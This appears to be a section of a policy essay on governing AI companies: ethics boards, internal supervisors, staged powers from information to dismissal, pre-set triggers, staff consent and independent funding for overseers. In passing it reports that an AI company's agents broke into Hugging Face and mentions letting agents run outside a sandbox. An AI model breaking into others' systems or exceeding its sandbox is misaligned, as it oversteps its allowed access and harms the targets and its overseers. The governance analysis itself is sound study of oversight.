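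The best objection to Tallarita is that public authorities may act too slowly. California took months to sue over the Hugging Face incident, while an overseer may have only days to stop a dangerous test. Even a much faster regulator would probably rely on people inside the company to report the danger. Tallarita accepts that good corporate governance can help during the transition to public control.

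Lévesque is equally skeptical, concluding that Google, OpenAI and Anthropic "all ultimately move to the beat of the market" because they need so much capital. This is too strong if it covers every decision. Anthropic refused the Pentagon's terms and OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, although neither decision is known to have come from an overseer. Lévesque's narrower claim, that structure alone does not make companies keep their promises, fits the evidence well.

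A stock market listing adds to the pressure for profit but also gives outsiders new ways to influence a company, as Lévesque (2026) outlined in *Coming Soon*. They can campaign as shareholders or use securities law, which punishes companies that mislead investors. In May 2026, ten state attorneys general asked the federal securities regulator to examine OpenAI's eventual listing documents carefully. They worried about Altman's reported stakes in companies that do business with OpenAI, and about state pension funds that might have to buy its shares (Bloomberg Government, *State Legal Leaders Seek SEC Probe of OpenAI's Public Offering*, 2026).

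Securities law could make it expensive for a company to exaggerate its overseer's powers. But it protects investors from deception, so it wouldn't stop a company that openly puts revenue first from releasing dangerous models. Shareholder campaigns are also unlikely to succeed at Anthropic, where the founders' share carries a majority of the general vote.

### Employees and suppliers who own shares

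*Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance*, a 2025 chapter in the Harvard Law Review, argues that AI companies have been defending themselves against the wrong people. The economists Oliver Hart and Luigi Zingales coined the term "amoral drift" for the way listed companies shed their social commitments. A bidder might offer a high price for a "clean" company, planning to make it "dirty" and more profitable. Each small shareholder knows that one vote will not decide the outcome, feels little responsibility and sells. Directors who want to keep their jobs may therefore adopt the dirty policy before any bidder appears.

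OpenAI and Anthropic weakened their shareholders to prevent this, but they paid employees and suppliers partly in shares. The chapter calls these groups "superstakeholders" because they want profit as much as any investor and can cripple the company by leaving. It considers giving employees more shares if the company meets safety goals and fewer if it has accidents. It suggests that an outside body, such as Anthropic's trust, should measure the results, since a board that had drifted from its mission could manipulate them.

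According to the chapter itself, such shares usually pay out after about three years, while some dangers may take much longer to appear. The shares are also a weak deterrent against unlikely disasters. Suppose a risky release would raise the value of an employee's shares from 80 to 100, but the employee would lose them all if it caused an accident within three years. The employee gains on average as long as the chance of an accident is below 20%. An overseer worried about a catastrophe would want to act at a much lower risk.

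The chapter also discusses issuing special debt so that the company can pay staff and suppliers in cash. The company would not have to repay one kind of bond if it met its social goals. Another kind would turn into shares if the founders abandoned the mission, reducing other shareholders' stakes. Both would give profit-minded shareholders a reason to protect the mission, but few investors would buy them on the scale that AI development requires. No leading AI developer is known to have tried either.

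### Binding boards and outside supervisors

*How to design an AI ethics board* (Schuett, Reuel and Carlier, 2023) responds to the failures at Google and Axon. It suggests making the ethics board a separate legal entity, with a contract that can make the board's decisions binding on the company. The company would fund the board indirectly, for several years at a time. Removing a member would take a special majority and a special reason, and members could not lose their seats over the substance of a decision.

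These designs also cover procedure. A board that needs too many votes or too many members present to act will tend to do nothing, and one that can hold urgent meetings only at the company's request cannot respond to an emergency. Axon's old board had two official meetings a year.

Ben & Jerry's independent directors formally had much of this, and most of them still lost their seats. Schuett and colleagues acknowledge that a contract can make a company liable for disobeying but cannot force it to obey. They also expect many companies to refuse to create such a powerful board. Axon's behavior supports that prediction, since it replaced its ethics board in late 2022 with a council that comments on a limited number of products.

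*Who Can Say No?* proposes putting a supervisor inside each AI developer, with an employee's access and the authority to stop any action on a short, published list. The list covers starting a training run above a certain size, releasing a model above a certain capability, and letting AI agents operate outside a sandbox. A concern would go to a named senior manager, then the board, then an independent body, with a time limit at each step. The company would also record who made each important decision and who had challenged it beforehand.

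This plan would make up for the SSC's dependence on management for information and its lack of known influence over research. The best objection, which appears in the paper itself, is that a contract is weakest when it is most needed, because a company that faces losing years of work can withdraw, restructure or move the project abroad. The paper's hope is that investors, insurers and cloud providers will insist on supervision until lawmakers require it, but many of them profit from faster development. Three of the four people who wrote the paper disclose that they also work on tools for reviewing decisions.

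Fan and Nguyen propose a law requiring AI startups to have a board-level safety committee. This would at least cover companies that never volunteered for oversight. But OpenAI already had a safety committee when its agents broke into Hugging Face, so requiring only a committee would not fix much.

All of these proposals assume that overseers do too little. Fried and Reiter (2026), in *AI Corporate Governance and Ben & Jerry's Risk*, argue that powerful overseers may also do too much and defeat their own mission. The Ben & Jerry's directors wanted to end sales in the West Bank, but the Israeli licensee gained permanent rights to continue them. After the failed dismissal at OpenAI, several safety-minded researchers eventually left to start competing companies. Fried and Reiter count only three companies whose overseers could override investors, so two failures do not establish a rule. But in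 both cases the overseers began the public fight with a drastic step, which is a reason to give overseers less drastic options.

### Information, delay, veto, dismissal

Schuett and colleagues mention that an ethics board might be able to veto a deployment or "at least delay" it. The difference matters because an overseer whose only power is drastic will rarely find it worth using.

Let *p* be the probability that a model will cause serious harm, *H* the size of that harm, and *C* the cost of acting to prevent it. If acting works, the overseer should act when the expected harm exceeds the cost:

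*pH* > *C*, which means *p* > *C*/*H*.

Suppose the harm would be 200 units and dismissing the chief executive would do 100 units of damage, including any caused by angry staff and investors. (All the numbers here are invented.) The overseer should then dismiss the chief executive only if the risk is above 50%. If a short delay would do 5 units of damage, it is justified when the risk is above 2.5%. At a risk of 10%, the expected harm is 20 units, so the overseer should order a delay if it can, but should do nothing if it can only dismiss people.

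| Power | Cost of using it | Risk that justifies it | Record so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| Information | Close to 0 | Close to 0% | The SSC and Anthropic's trustees can ask for it, but little is known about what they have asked |
| Delay | 5 | 2.5% | The SSC formally requested two, apparently without resistance |
| Veto on a release | 40 | 20% | The SSC has one, but has not publicly used it |
| Dismissal | 100 | 50% | OpenAI's board had to reverse one, while Novo Nordisk's foundation replaced most of a board |

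An overseer would normally use these powers in order. A right to information lets it question staff and read incident reports before it suspects anyone. If OpenAI's directors had interviewed executives every month, a few more questions in October 2023 would have attracted less attention.

A delay then gives the overseer time to investigate. It should end on a fixed date unless the overseer renews it, so that managers know what they are accepting. *Who Can Say No?* recommends a short emergency stop that only an independent body can extend, and a fast right of appeal. Employees also have far less reason to quit over a two-week delay than over the dismissal of their chief executive. If the investigation confirms the danger, the overseer can veto the release. It needs to dismiss people only if they ignore the veto or keep hiding problems.

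An overseer that acts on low risks will be wrong most of the time. If it ordered every delay at a risk of exactly 2.5%, 39 out of 40 would prove unnecessary. The 40 delays would cost 200 in total, as much as the harm they prevented, and managers would remember the 39 unnecessary ones. The overseer could lose its legitimacy even though its decisions were reasonable.

A delay may also do more harm than it seems to. If a competitor would use the time to take the lead, the true harm might be 20, and the threshold would rise to 10%. Managers have an interest in exaggerating this harm, so the overseer needs its own estimate.

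### Why a mild power needs a severe one behind it

A delay does not make a model safer unless somebody fixes the problem before it ends. If managers do so with probability *r*, the overseer should order a delay only when

*p* > 5/(200*r*).

If they always fix the problem, the threshold is 2.5%. If they fix it one time in five, the threshold rises to 12.5%, and if they never fix it, the delay has no benefit.

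Managers are more likely to fix the problem if they expect to be worse off otherwise. Suppose the repair would cost them 10 and a veto would cost them 40. If they care only about money, they will make the repair only if they think the chance of a veto is above 25%. An overseer with no veto, or one that nobody expects it to use, has to hope that the managers care about safety for its own sake.

The criminologist Braithwaite made a similar argument about government regulators in *Convergence in Models of Regulatory Strategy* (1990). He wrote that regulators can "speak softly" if they carry big sticks, but that they also need a range of smaller ones. Ayres and Braithwaite developed this idea into the enforcement pyramid in *Responsive Regulation*. Regulators spend most of their time at the pyramid's wide base, persuading companies to comply. Warnings and penalties come higher up, and the most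 severe sanction, such as taking away a company's license, is at the narrow top. Gunningham (2023) explains that regulators move up only when dialogue fails and come back down when the company cooperates.

Sanctions that fall between talking to a company and closing it down make a regulator's threats believable. A regulator without them will rarely close the company down, and the company knows that. OpenAI's board was in much the same position in 2023, but it did use its most severe power and then had to back down.

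John Braithwaite lists several studies as evidence that regulation by gradual escalation works, but Mascini (2013), in *Why was the enforcement pyramid so influential?*, notes that regulators have found it difficult in practice. They may also hold back from using their strongest powers. *Who Can Say No?* gives the example of Switzerland's financial regulator, which had worried about the bank Credit Suisse for years and used many of its powers, but never the strongest. The bank collapsed over a weekend in 2023.

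A severe sanction can also backfire. *Limits on Violence; Limits on Responsive Regulatory Theory* cites research finding that nonviolent resistance to governments is twice as likely to succeed as armed struggle, and that it is less effective when a violent group joins in. The paper concludes that the argument for severe sanctions does not hold for every kind of social action. Dismissing Altman similarly united most of OpenAI's staff against the board.

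Regulators also have an advantage over company overseers because the companies they regulate usually cannot replace them. An overseer's strongest sanction may therefore have to come from outside the company, for example from an attorney general who can go to court when managers ignore a veto. Staged powers are only partly tested. The SSC's two delays suggest that the lower stages work in ordinary times, but no AI company's overseer is known to have gone from a delay to a veto against determined managers.

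### Triggers fixed in advance

Stock exchanges halt trading when prices fall by a set amount, under rules they wrote when markets were calm. An AI company could likewise decide in advance which test results would stop a training run or a release. The overseer would then not have to argue for a pause during a crisis, and staff would have less reason to see the pause as an attack on their managers.

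*Who Can Say No?* proposes one trigger based on how far safety checks have fallen behind. Each company would publish how long a model took to build and how long independent reviewers took to check it. It would also state in advance which checks it must finish before the next step.

AI companies have already tested triggers, with mixed results. OpenAI followed its own framework when it slowed down its Astra model, but Anthropic dropped its promise not to train more powerful models without adequate safeguards. A trigger is weak if managers can change it as soon as it becomes inconvenient. Requiring the overseer's consent to changes, or delaying them by six months, would help, but no AI company has tested either rule in a crisis.

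Someone also has to decide whether a trigger's condition has been met, so rules "relocate" discretion rather than remove it (*Who Can Say No?*). In June 2026, OpenAI's on-call staff let a flagged run continue. A trigger would have helped there only if the alert had stopped the run automatically or if someone outside the team had judged the alert.

### Publicly stated reasons

To avoid repeating the OpenAI board's silence, an overseer could prepare a statement with examples before it acts and find out which witnesses will let it use their names.

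No board has tried this in a comparable crisis, and the evidence from elsewhere is not very encouraging. Public criticism from the Wall Street Journal's special committee did not bring back the paper's editor, and Meta still puts off recommendations that its Oversight Board has explained in detail. Even Murati and Sutskever, who knew the case against Altman, signed the employees' letter. Good reasons might win an overseer time and a few allies, but they probably could not overcome a strong threat to leave.

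An overseer can also have legitimate reasons for secrecy, such as protecting a whistleblower or not describing a security flaw. *Who Can Say No?* suggests publishing a summary that names whoever made the decision, while a supervisor keeps the evidence and the names of those who objected. The company could withhold other details only if it said why and for how long.

A written record would also help judges. An opinion article in Fortune (2026) proposes a "social business judgment standard", under which courts would review whether a company's leaders used a serious process to make a safety decision. But a company with good lawyers can produce an impressive record of a bad decision, and a court would usually see that record only after the decision was made.

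### Staff consent obtained before a crisis

Employees may be more willing to accept a painful decision if they have already agreed to the procedure used to make it. They would also have a shared standard, which OpenAI's employees lacked in 2023.

Telling employees and investors about a company's mission, even in their contracts, does not ensure that they will accept financial losses for it. OpenAI's contracts described its nonprofit mission, according to *Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance*, and its website advised investors to think of their money "in the spirit of a donation". But when the board endangered the share sale, few people treated their money as a donation.

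In a stronger but untested version, employees could vote every year on who may order a pause, how long it may last and what happens to their pay. The company could promise to go ahead with planned share sales during a pause, or to compensate staff for the delay. Either promise would weaken the financial motive for a revolt, which an appeal to the mission leaves in place. Anthropic's employee vote on one board seat is a partial step, but it would take place during a dispute, when employees already know what they would lose if either side won.

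Prior consent could also give employees too much influence. If they have to approve the procedure, they may insist on very short pauses or a high standard of proof. An overseer might reasonably accept somewhat weaker powers in exchange for the staff's support, but not powers that expire before an investigation can finish.

### Independent money, staff and lawyers

An overseer with its own analysts can check what managers tell it, and one with its own lawyers can prepare for a confrontation without alerting the company. *Who Can Say No?* suggests that AI companies pay into a common fund, so that none of them pays its own supervisor directly. It describes how a separate team at NASA, with its own managers and budget, checks critical software. The paper's test of independence is who can fire the supervisor and "who pays the pension".

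Giving an overseer independent resources has a better record than most of the other features, though mostly outside AI. Bank supervisors have been funded by the state or a levy for about a century. Meta's irrevocable trust has kept the Oversight Board running, but only with further payments from Meta. A well-funded supervisor may still hesitate, as the collapse of Credit Suisse showed.

The main objection to independence is that it can isolate an overseer. Schuett and colleagues point out that people inside a company find information more easily and understand its culture better. The few experts who can judge an advanced model have often worked for an AI company or hope to. Schuett and colleagues suggest that overseers build relationships with trusted employees and compare several sources, since managers may be too positive and whistleblowers too negative.

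No AI developer's overseer is publicly known to have a substantial staff of its own, so the most important version of this feature is untested. The OpenAI Foundation could easily afford one. Fifty analysts and lawyers at $1 million each would cost $50 million a year, less than 0.04% of the $130 billion that its shares were worth in October 2025. The Foundation could hire them without a new law, but most of the directors who would have to approve the expense also sit on the company's board.
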